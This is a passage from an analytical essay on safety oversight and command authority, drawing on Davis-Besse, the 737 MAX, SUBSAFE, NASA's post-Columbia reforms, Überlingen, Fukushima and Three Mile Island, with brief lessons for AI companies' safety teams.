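Even a regulator with legal power to stop the work may set itself the same impossible burden of proof. In 2001 inspectors at the Oconee nuclear plant found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. A nozzle that broke off could let cooling water escape. The NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could wait. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but they didn't issue it and instead accepted a shutdown on 16 February 2002.

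The inspection found cracked nozzles and, more seriously, a hole about the size of a pineapple where boric acid from a leak had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel liner roughly a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's cooling water. The liner held, but the plant stayed shut for two years.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the wish to save FirstEnergy money had strongly influenced the decision. He also found that the agency had informally come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant. Its legal standard instead requires the operator to give reasonable assurance that the plant is safe. The NRC's chairman disputed these findings. The staff had judged that seven more weeks of operation would add little risk, but they had relied partly on what the company told them. FirstEnergy acknowledged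 in 2006 that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the vessel and past inspections, and it agreed to pay $28 million. The NRC was independent and had the authority to close the plant, but it got much of its information from the company that ran it.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Aviation regulators depend on companies even more directly. The FAA authorises some manufacturers to choose employees who check and approve designs on its behalf. The practical argument for this system is that the people who know a new airplane best usually work for the company building it, and the FAA could not hire enough of them. At the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of forty-odd people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees at Boeing. Boeing paid their salaries, although they were supposed to exercise their judgement for the FAA.

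Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In each, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Business pressure had led Boeing to suppress many safety activities surrounding this software, according to Kroll and colleagues. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the airplane published the results of a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the employees acting for the FAA who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences if they reported it. The survey measured what employees felt, so it can't show how many approvals the pressure changed. But because some employees worried about reporting pressure, the complaints may have understated the problem.

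MCAS was also assessed in parts. A 2019 review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that Boeing's certification documents never evaluated the software as a complete function. Different groups received different parts of the description. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail at low speeds. Some documents that FAA engineers used still described the weaker version, so a specialist with full authority to object could have seen no reason to do so.

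In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say over who joins such units and made it an offence, punishable by fines, for a company's supervisors to interfere with them. It also ordered an expert panel to review how manufacturers were using their delegated powers. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the members still had reason to fear for their salaries and their place in the order of layoffs, because the reorganisation had not fully separated their careers from the business.

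The FAA had also taken back one of the tasks it had delegated to Boeing, issuing the final certificate that clears each new airplane to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The same month, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for safety violations. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the member had found that it didn't meet the standards. The FAA did learn of this case, which may mean that people had become readier to report pressure, but the new law had clearly not ended the pressure.

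### How the US Navy divides the power

The US Navy took a different approach after the submarine USS Thresher sank in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Its SUBSAFE programme covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface in an emergency. Thomas Eccles, a former chief engineer of the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, calls the programme's basic principle a balanced separation of authorities.

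Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes an arrangement in which the programme manager controls the project but may choose only from options that an independent technical authority has already found acceptable. The technical authority sets the standards and is accountable for the quality of its technical decisions. A third group, responsible for safety and quality assurance, checks that everyone has complied. If a valve fails to meet the standard and a replacement would delay delivery by a month, the programme manager can pick the cheapest acceptable valve or the one that arrives soonest, but can't decide to keep the old one. Mulloy did have the power to make that kind of decision about the shuttle's boosters.

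SUBSAFE also puts the burden of proof on the shipyard. Before a submarine is certified, the shipyard must produce facts that someone else can verify from observation, measurement or testing. Good welding isn't enough without that evidence. Estimates of the probability of an accident don't count, because usually nobody can verify them. If the Challenger teleconference had followed SUBSAFE's rules, Thiokol's managers would have had to produce test results for seals at 26°F, and there were none.

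By its own count, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At the same rate it would have lost another sixteen by 2011. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Luck can't plausibly explain such a drop, but SUBSAFE can't be credited with all of it, because submarine design, training and the size of the fleet also changed over those years.

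Sources disagree about Scorpion's status under SUBSAFE. Kroll and colleagues describe it as the only ship covered by the programme to be lost in an accident, after the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, says that Scorpion had no certificate because of schedule pressure. The Navy told Congress in 2003 that the ship was not certified, which should settle that point. Both descriptions can be true if the programme applied to Scorpion but the ship had not yet met its requirements. Nobody has established why it sank, so the missing work may have been unrelated. Still, the claim that no certified submarine has ever been lost leaves out Scorpion. SUBSAFE's engineers could withhold their approval, but in 1968 the Navy sent the submarine to sea without a certificate.

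Certified submarines have had at least one severe test since. In January 2005 USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One crew member died and others were injured, but the hull did not flood and the ship returned to port under its own power. People in the programme told Leveson they count this as a success.

SUBSAFE has had lapses. Until 1986 the Navy audited individual ships but not the shipyards or its own headquarters. That year the programme's leaders decided they had become complacent and began auditing every level, including senior management, every two years. Leveson thinks most of the programme's features could work in private industry, but she notes that private companies have different basic goals from the Navy's. She also says the arrangement works only because the Navy's leaders uphold the requirements when a programme manager complains that he can't meet them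 and deliver on time.

### NASA's attempt to copy it

NASA had been studying SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, before it lost a second shuttle, Columbia. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), completed six weeks before the accident, noted that the Navy seldom waived requirements and had a separate organisation to check that people met them. After the accident, NASA officials told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. CAIB, the board investigating the accident, found that the agency did not work this way in practice. Engineers had wanted pictures of the shuttle's damaged wing while it was in orbit, but never got them. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's requirements and every waiver to them.

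NASA set one up under its chief engineer, called the Independent Technical Authority (ITA). Senior engineers known as technical warrant holders would make the technical decisions in their fields, with a budget and management chain separate from the shuttle programme's. Engineers called trusted agents would help them while still working on projects.

Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, looked for ways NASA's new Independent Technical Authority (ITA) could fail. It might approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long to decide, or make a good decision that had no effect. They checked each part of NASA's safety structure for these four kinds of failure and listed about 250 risks. They also built a computer simulation of the shuttle programme, whose linked models covered launch rates, safety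 staffing, incident investigations and the ITA, among other things. They ran it 200 times, randomly varying the ITA's starting conditions by up to 30% in either direction.

In more than 75% of the runs, the ITA quickly gained credibility and risk stayed low for a long time. In the rest, the ITA's credibility rose briefly and then collapsed. Without enough money, staff or support, the warrant holders had little lasting effect and lost credibility. Accidents followed, and managers put more resources into safety, but by then nobody took much notice of the warrant holders. The safety staff were overwhelmed by problems and started issuing waivers to keep the shuttle flying. Even the successful runs carried a danger, because people gradually came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere.

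The simulation also suggested which warning signs to watch. The number of incidents under investigation gave earlier warning than the number of waivers, because a backlog pushes investigators to cut corners and leaves more problems unsolved. Growth in waivers, an obvious sign to track, became noticeable in the model only once risk was already rising fast. Another promising sign was whether the ITA could still recruit the best engineers, since people inside an organisation know which jobs carry influence.

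The 75% figure is the share of simulated cases that turned out well, not the probability that the real ITA would work, and it depends on the conditions the researchers chose to vary. They built that part of the model from NASA's plan and their own experience of the agency, and the ITA programme partly funded the study. Their criticism of the design is therefore more informative than their encouraging results. The design shielded the warrant holders, but not the trusted agents, from budget and schedule pressure. Much of the information the warrant holders would use to make decisions came from safety analysts outside the ITA.

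NASA did not keep the original design for long. By 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it was replacing the warrant holders with a system that delegated technical authority through the chief engineer and the field centre directors to the centres' own engineers. The likely reason is that the warrant holders were a small corps run from headquarters, separate from the departments that had most of the expertise. Staff had also shown little enthusiasm for the post-Columbia changes. SpaceNews reported that a technical assistant on the space station programme told managers at a 2005 conference that there was "no buy-in at the grassroots level".

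The replacement keeps programme managers from controlling the pay of the engineers who may overrule them. But it also brings back some of the danger the ITA was meant to remove, because a centre director wants the centre's projects to succeed, as Marshall's director did in 1986. The shuttle-era failures don't show which risk is greater.

### Independence and knowledge of the work

At Marshall and Boeing, safety staff depended on the business they were checking, which is an argument for making them separate. The Johnson Space Center in Houston is an argument for putting them inside the project. It had many safety engineers, some of them well outside Marshall's chain of command, but the Presidential Commission found that their lack of expertise in Marshall's hardware limited their oversight. AI companies that move safety researchers in and out of product teams face the same choice.

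An example with invented numbers illustrates why neither arrangement is satisfactory. Suppose an engineer inside a project notices 80% of its serious problems but, with a promotion at stake, presses only 30% of those hard enough to stop the work. He stops the work over 24% of the problems (0.8 × 0.3). An outside inspector with nothing to fear presses 90% of the problems she notices hard enough, but she notices only 30%, so she stops the work over 27%. Someone with his knowledge and her freedom would stop it over 72%. Moving staff from one arrangement to the other may therefore achieve little if they lose as much knowledge as they gain in freedom.

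Safety staff can have some independence and still know the work well. An engineer can sit with the project team every day while someone outside the project sets her pay, decides on her promotion and hears her appeals. SUBSAFE instead brings in auditors from other sites. According to Leveson, a typical audit team has twenty to thirty people, about 80% of them from other shipyards and facilities in the programme. These visitors know the work because they do it themselves, and they don't depend on the managers of the site they are auditing. They also take what they learn back to their own sites. But they visit only occasionally, so someone on site still has to watch the work between audits.

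An organisation can also give stop authority to the people doing the work, as the Navy does on its carriers' flight decks. NASA claimed to have done the same before the Columbia accident. But a sailor can halt flight operations without proving that an aircraft will crash. He can see the danger, and operations can resume within minutes. Postponing a launch costs far more and may depend on evidence that only specialists can interpret, so people may not use their authority to stop it, even if everyone has it.

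Stronger authority will also produce more mistaken stops. Dulac and colleagues listed overcautious and slow decisions among the ITA's main risks, because each one reduces the support the safety staff need for the next. They saw spreading technical decisions among more people as a remedy for the delays, since a few overworked experts would no longer hold up everyone else. Writing down which decisions each person may take then becomes even more important, because otherwise the stronger authority will lead to new disputes about who owns a decision.

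## Who is in command during an emergency

Two managers who both believe a decision is theirs can usually settle the matter over a few days of meetings, but in an emergency they may have less than a minute. Two people or systems with legitimate authority may give conflicting orders, or someone who could act may wait for approval when nobody is sure it is required. Conflicting orders contributed to a mid-air collision over southern Germany in 2002. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a plant manager faced both problems within a day.

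### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Airliners carry a device called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) as a last defence against midair collision. It works independently of controllers on the ground. When two aircraft approach each other, each one's device uses signals from the other to calculate how close they will come. At high altitude, it alerts the crew to the other aircraft about 48 seconds before the closest point, and at about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two devices coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

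On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed near Überlingen. Zurich air traffic control was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigator BFU, describes a lone controller doing several people's jobs. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had cut off his main telephone system and, without his realising it, the visual alert for converging aircraft. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus from the next workstation, on a different radio frequency. He noticed the conflict at least a minute too late to keep the planes the required distance apart.

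| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS traffic alert | TCAS traffic alert |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb"; the crew has just begun to descend | TCAS: "descend"; the crew obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats his order | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent"; the crew obeys |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its descent by radio |
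| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

A copilot sitting behind the Tupolev's two pilots, with no duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS had issued a climb instruction. The instructor in the right-hand seat replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order and told them the other plane was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus. TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground, and he did not hear the Boeing crew's report. The two planes collided, and all 71 people on board died.

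Either the controller's order or the TCAS instructions alone would probably have prevented the collision. The planes hit at 34,890 feet, about 1,100 feet below their starting height. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. If the Tupolev had climbed or stayed level while the Boeing obeyed TCAS, the gap would have been at least as large. Together, the two safeguards created a danger, much as one would expect from Perrow's theory.

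### Which order came first in the rules

The rules did not make clear whether the Tupolev's crew should follow the controller or TCAS. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use "their best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Another ICAO document warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory, but it dealt mainly with equipment specifications. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller's instructions took priority.

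The Tupolev's manual treated a good lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS advisory. The crew could not descend as the controller ordered without breaking that prohibition. European guidance from 1998 stated that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, but it was not legally binding on either airline.

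Once a pilot reported that he was following an advisory, the controller was not to change the aircraft's path until the conflict was over. But this rule depended on a radio call from a crew that was busy avoiding a collision, on a frequency that somebody else might be using. The Boeing's crew made its call 23 seconds after the advisory, which the BFU thought was the earliest it could manage.

The BFU assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. If so, they followed the controller because his instruction came seven seconds earlier, when the rules should have determined which instruction to follow. The investigators accepted that a pilot should in principle have the final say, but argued that in this situation he has no better basis for deciding than the advisory. He can't judge another plane's height by eye on a dark night or tell that the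 other crew is receiving the opposite instruction.

The airline's documents named the pilot in the left-hand seat as the Tupolev's commander, but the aviation ministry's documents named the instructor. The investigators concluded that the instructor was in command, and did not list the discrepancy among the causes.

Controllers in Karlsruhe, who handled the neighbouring airspace, had also seen the danger. Their alert went off about two minutes before the collision, and they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. In theory they could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but they had to coordinate any action outside their area with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach. The BFU defended their decision not to broadcast, because it would have broken the rules, confused everyone and very probably not prevented the collision. A third voice might have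 made matters worse, but a rule that requires someone's agreement should also cover what to do when that person doesn't answer.

### The warning from Japan

The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard converged south-west of Tokyo. A controller mixed up their flight numbers and told the wrong jet, a climbing Boeing 747, to descend. Its TCAS then instructed the crew to climb, but the pilot kept descending. The other jet, a DC-10, was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The 747's crew avoided it at the last moment with a violent manoeuvre, and the two jets passed about 135 metres apart. The Japan Times' *JAL near-collision report released* (2001) reported that 88 passengers and 12 crew were injured.

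That newspaper article appeared in June 2001, so the conflict between controller and TCAS was public knowledge a year before Überlingen. The Japanese investigators' final report came too late. They submitted it to their minister on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the German collision. As Dawn (2002) reported, they recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. BFU made a similar recommendation to ICAO that October, without waiting to finish its investigation, and ICAO changed its rules in November 2003. The aviation safety site SKYbrary quotes the amended instruction: "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre. (RA stands for resolution advisory.)

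The new rule did not guarantee that crews would obey it. In June 2011 a Germanwings Airbus and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. According to a summary of the Swiss investigators' report that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions. A forum post is weak evidence for the details, but the switch is plausible because pilots spend their careers obeying controllers and may never face a real conflict between a controller and TCAS. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in a classroom and seen it demonstrated in a parked aircraft, but had never practised responding to it in a simulator.

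### Four parties at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off nearly all electric power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The three operating reactors shut down automatically. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat long after a shutdown, and the plant had lost most of its means of removing that heat.

Masao Yoshida, the plant manager, commanded the response on site. TEPCO's head office in Tokyo was responsible for supporting him. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had to gather information and advise ministers, and Prime Minister Naoto Kan led the government's emergency headquarters. The official plan relied on an emergency centre near the plant to coordinate these parties, but the disaster had knocked out its power and most of its communications. Much of the coordination therefore moved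 to the prime minister's office, which had little direct information about the reactors.

Soon after midnight, Yoshida told his staff to prepare to vent reactor 1. Venting releases steam from the containment, the steel vessel around the reactor, so that rising pressure doesn't burst it. Venting also releases radioactive material, so TEPCO asked the government to agree. Ministers agreed at about 1:30 a.m., but the pressure didn't fall until the afternoon.

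The vent valves had no power, so workers had to try to open them by hand in dark and highly radioactive parts of the building. TEPCO was also waiting for confirmation that people nearby had left, but ministers began to suspect that it was stalling. Shortly before seven, the industry minister issued a legal order to vent, but the valves still had no power. Kan flew to the plant and pressed Yoshida in person to vent.

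NAIIC (2012), an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, concluded that this intervention took up the time of people on site and confused the chain of command. It also criticised TEPCO's head office for failing to explain the situation to the government, and for passing on the wishes of the prime minister's office instead of supporting the plant. Still, getting the government's agreement took much less time than opening the valves. Clearer command would have spared Yoshida some distraction, but venting might not have happened much earlier.

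That evening the plant was running out of fresh water, and Yoshida had ordered his staff to pump seawater into reactor 1. Salt damages a reactor, and TEPCO's own account describes the decision as one that would lead to the unit's decommissioning. Pumping began just after seven, while officials in Tokyo were still discussing whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction. Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO representative at the prime minister's office, telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop until Kan had approved. Kan had not ordered a halt, but Takekuro apparently believed that pumping shouldn't go ahead before Kan had decided, and head office went along with him.

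Yoshida thought stopping the pumps would be dangerous. He quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to ignore the order he was about to give. Then he ordered a halt over the video link, loudly enough for Tokyo to hear, and the pumps kept running. Until late May, TEPCO's timeline showed a 55-minute interruption. The company then disclosed that the pumping had not been interrupted, and later gave Yoshida a verbal reprimand.

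Yoshida was right to continue, given what he knew that evening, although TEPCO later found that much of the water pumped into the plant's reactors had leaked into other pipes before reaching the fuel. But his method was a poor substitute for recognised authority. It left Tokyo with a false picture of the reactor, and a manager whose judgement was wrong could have used it just as effectively. Command at the top of government also remained a problem after the accident. International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) criticised the prime minister's office for again lacking an effective command structure during the COVID-19 pandemic.

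### Settling command beforehand

US federal flight rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority on its operation (14 CFR 91.3). In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands. If the FAA asks, the pilot must then explain the departure in writing. A pilot with smoke in the cabin can therefore turn back at once and write any required report after landing.

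This settles who decides, but it doesn't help the pilot decide correctly. The Tupolev's instructor had the authority to choose which instruction to follow, and he chose the wrong one. A fixed order of precedence works better when the conflict is foreseeable, there are only seconds to act, and safety depends on two crews making compatible choices. Personal judgement is more useful when nobody has foreseen the situation. Aviation uses both, so pilots must normally follow a TCAS advisory but may depart from it if following it would endanger the aircraft.

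Nuclear plants have a similar problem, because their licences restrict what operators may do and no licence can cover every accident. Paragraph (x) of 10 CFR 50.54, an NRC rule, lets a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the action beforehand. Such an operator is on shift whenever the reactor is running, so the plant does not have to wait for the NRC or a company executive, but it must notify the NRC within an hour.

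A rule like this would have let Yoshida use seawater without asking the regulator. It wouldn't have protected him from Takekuro, because it releases a plant from its licence conditions, not from its head office's orders. American emergency plans partly address this problem by naming an on-site coordinator who may begin emergency measures immediately and without anyone else's agreement. The company still has to make sure its executives respect that authority when they disagree with the coordinator.

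The Berkeley researchers found that when flight operations on aircraft carriers speed up, decisions pass to whoever knows most. La Porte and Paula Consolini later described a separate pattern for emergencies such as a fire on deck, in which sailors take up roles they have already rehearsed. So the crew doesn't have to work out during the fire who knows most about it.

The copilot sitting behind the Tupolev's pilots apparently understood TCAS better than the instructor in command. Moving authority to the copilot would have saved both planes. But the instructor had only seconds to recognise that his colleague was right, and the copilot had no assigned role that would have made the instructor listen. Carrier crews work together every day and have seen one another's judgement tested. A crisis team of strangers, or of executives who normally leave technical matters to others, can't assume it will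 recognise expertise as quickly.

### Many may stop, few may restart

Under the carrier rule, any sailor can halt flight operations. It makes sense to give far fewer people the power to restart them, because a single mistake has a different effect in each case. Suppose twenty people are watching an operation, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a particular danger. The danger goes unchecked 70% of the time if only one of them may stop the work, but less than 0.1% of the time if any of them may stop it and they notice independently.

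Now suppose the work has stopped and the danger remains, but each person has a 5% chance of wrongly believing it has passed. If any of the twenty may restart the work, the chance that someone does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With one named person in charge of restarting, it is 5%. If two people must agree and they judge independently, it falls to 0.25%. In practice people share information and influence one another, so the differences would be smaller, but a power is still more likely to be used when more people hold it, whether they are right or wrong.

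American nuclear plants make a similar distinction between shutting a reactor down and restarting it. Operators are expected to shut it down when its safety is in doubt, even if they don't yet know the cause. Before restarting the reactor, the plant reviews why it shut down and whether the equipment responded properly. An AI company with a rule for pausing a training run after an alert, as OpenAI has, also needs to decide who may resume the run and on what evidence.

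When many people can stop the work, there will be more needless stops. If each of the twenty halts it by mistake once in a thousand shifts, there will be a needless stop about once in fifty shifts. On a flight deck, where a stop takes ten minutes, that is a minor loss. A factory that runs three shifts a day and needs a week to restart would lose a week's production after every two and a half weeks of work, and its managers would soon discourage people from using the power. It would be better to let anyone call a short hold, during which a named person must decide whether to extend it. Even a short hold can be dangerous, though, if aircraft waiting to land are low on fuel.

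Users can also lose trust in a safety system that gives needless orders. The designers of TCAS faced this problem when they let it reverse an advisory, for example from "climb" to "descend", if one crew went the wrong way. To prevent frequent reversals, they required several conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. Over Überlingen, the planes descended almost together and were never far enough apart to meet the conditions, so neither crew received a reversal. According to SKYbrary, the later version 7.1 can reverse advisories in encounters like the one in Japan, where both aircraft carried an older version that couldn't.

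An order to stop also has to mean moving to a safer condition. Takekuro told Yoshida to stop cooling the reactor, and anyone following a rule that every order to stop must be obeyed would have turned off the pumps. When a reactor is overheating, many people need the power to start cooling it, but only a few should have the power to end the cooling. Two aircraft on a collision course can't stop at all. An organisation therefore has to work out in advance which condition is safe for each operation, and who may take the operation out of that condition.

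## How a warning gets lost on its way to the person who can act

Deciding in advance who may stop an operation helps only if that person hears about the danger. Suppose a bus driver notices that her brakes feel soft on one long hill. Her warning can go astray in several ways before it reaches the engineer who can take the bus off the road:

- **It fits no category.** The defect form has a box for brakes that have failed, but hers haven't, so the clerk files it under "other".
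- **Someone summarises the danger away.** The clerk's daily report shortens it to "brakes soft, bus running", and the hill drops out.
- **It reaches the wrong person.** A shift supervisor reads the report, but he can't withdraw a bus and doesn't know who can.
- **Nobody answers.** The workshop manager means to reply and forgets. The driver assumes that someone has checked the brakes.
- **It comes by the wrong channel.** She telephones the engineer herself, and he tells her that drivers must report through their depot.

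A warning can get lost even when nobody is lazy or dishonest. Most of the losses described here occurred before the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 or during the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

### The memos before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the Ohio nuclear plant where inspectors would find a hole in the reactor lid in 2002. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank partly full of steam that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Steam escaped and the pressure fell. Water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer. The pressurizer's gauge therefore showed the water level rising while the reactor was losing water.

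Operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill up, because without its cushion of steam a surge in pressure could damage the pipes. When they saw the level rise, they shut off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power. After about twenty minutes they stopped the leak by closing another valve, and nothing was damaged.

Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both this reactor and the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, later traced what the company did with the lesson. On 1 November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the company, wrote to colleagues that customers might need more guidance on when to turn the pumps off. He proposed some wording and asked for their thoughts. The department that served operating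 plants replied in the operators' defence that they had done what they were trained to do, which was true but was also the reason to change the training.

Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, gave a stronger warning on 9 February 1978. He wrote that at full power the same mistake would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the reactor's core and damaged the fuel, and he called it a very serious matter. A week later he sent a revised version of his proposed instructions, under which operators would leave the pumps running until the water was safely below its boiling point, whatever the level in the pressurizer.

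The department that would have to send out these instructions reasonably worried that if the pumps kept running, the system might fill with water and burst something. On 3 August Donald Hallman, a manager there, put the question to Bruce Karrasch, whose group was responsible for how the plant's systems worked together. Hallman's memo began with possible damage to the pipes and a tank, and mentioned only near the end that the existing instructions might uncover the core. It set no date for an answer, and no senior manager would automatically find out if none came. The company told its customers nothing in the meantime, so the instructions that Dunn thought dangerous stayed in force.

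Hallman still had no answer when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, almost eight months later. The pressure fell, the level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. This reactor was running at nearly full power, and about half its core melted. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the pumps on.

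Others besides Kelly and Dunn had seen the problem. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded several earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event. An NRC official had pointed out in January 1978 that operators might misread the pressurizer, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had analysed the same risk. Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, but the company had not told its other customers.

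The commission thought that Dunn's warning could have prevented the accident if the company had acted on it. That seems likely, though not certain. The operators faced more than a hundred alarms in the first minutes, and a light on the control panel led them to think the valve had closed. But Dunn's rule would have worked even if they never found the leak, because they could have followed its instructions for the pumps without knowing why the water was boiling.

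### An anomaly or an action?

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank 82 seconds after liftoff and hit the left wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights. NASA noticed four of these losses at the time and recorded the first three as "in-flight anomalies". This meant that before the next launch, somebody had to resolve the problem or prove it didn't threaten the shuttle.

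The fourth came in October 2002, when a piece of foam from the shuttle Atlantis's tank damaged one of its boosters. The engineers who studied launch film recommended calling it an anomaly too. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers instead assigned the tank's engineers an "action" to find the cause and report back by a certain date. The deadline was postponed until after Columbia was due to return. Because the foam loss was only an action, the rules didn't require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's flight readiness review, and the documents for that review don't mention it.

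NASA also had two phrases for a hazard it had decided to live with. "Accepted risk" meant the danger was real but tolerable, while "not a safety-of-flight issue" meant the hazard didn't threaten the shuttle at all. After a foam loss in 1992, one NASA office classified it as an accepted risk and another as not a safety-of-flight issue. Ten years later managers were still arguing over which phrase to use, and the board thought the distinction had become blurred. A reader who saw either phrase in a file could reasonably conclude that somebody had dealt with the foam.

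### Three requests for pictures of the wing

NASA's film analysts spotted the strike the day after the launch. None of their cameras showed where the foam had hit or what it had done, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Over the next five days, three requests set out by different routes:

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the film analysts | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center |
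| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration in Houston |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, an engineering manager in Houston |

Rocha's group had an unclear status. NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team", with a checklist of duties and a place under the shuttle programme's managers. The group that formed was instead called the Debris Assessment Team, and those procedures didn't apply to it. The board found that the team had the right engineers but was in "organizational limbo", with no guidance except a 24 January date for presenting its results. Its members all wanted pictures, but they had little contact with the managers running the flight, so Rocha asked through his own engineering department. As a result, managers saw the request as something engineers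 would find interesting rather than something the flight needed.

Early on 22 January Hale telephoned a Defense Department representative, who was not the official contact for such requests. Austin had already called another military office to ask what a request would involve. The military began looking for suitable cameras. Austin then told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight. Ham asked him who wanted the pictures, then asked four other managers whether they had a "requirement" for them. All four said they had not requested any and knew of no official request. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request by 8:30 that morning, within 90 minutes of making it.

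Ham and other managers gave several reasons for not having the wing photographed. Notes from that day record her view that they couldn't do anything about damage even if they saw it. Managers also said that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt the crew's experiments, and they thought the pictures would be too blurred to show small damage. But nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's cameras were, and the board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out.

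Ham later defended the process, saying in Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003) that she had never received a formal request for pictures. The board's account is consistent with this, since Rocha had sent his request to Shack, and Hale and Austin had started theirs outside the official chain. But she had learned that somebody wanted pictures, and had looked for an official request instead of asking why. A NASA liaison officer later thanked the military for its quick response and asked it to make sure future requests came through official channels.

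The engineers also misunderstood the cancellation. It was mainly a response to the calls from Hale and Austin, but the Debris Assessment Team took it as a final refusal of its own request. A manager told Rocha's co-chair that the team would get pictures only if it had a "mandatory need". The board later asked team members what that meant, and most shrugged. As on the Challenger teleconference, the burden of proof was on the engineers. They apparently had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it.

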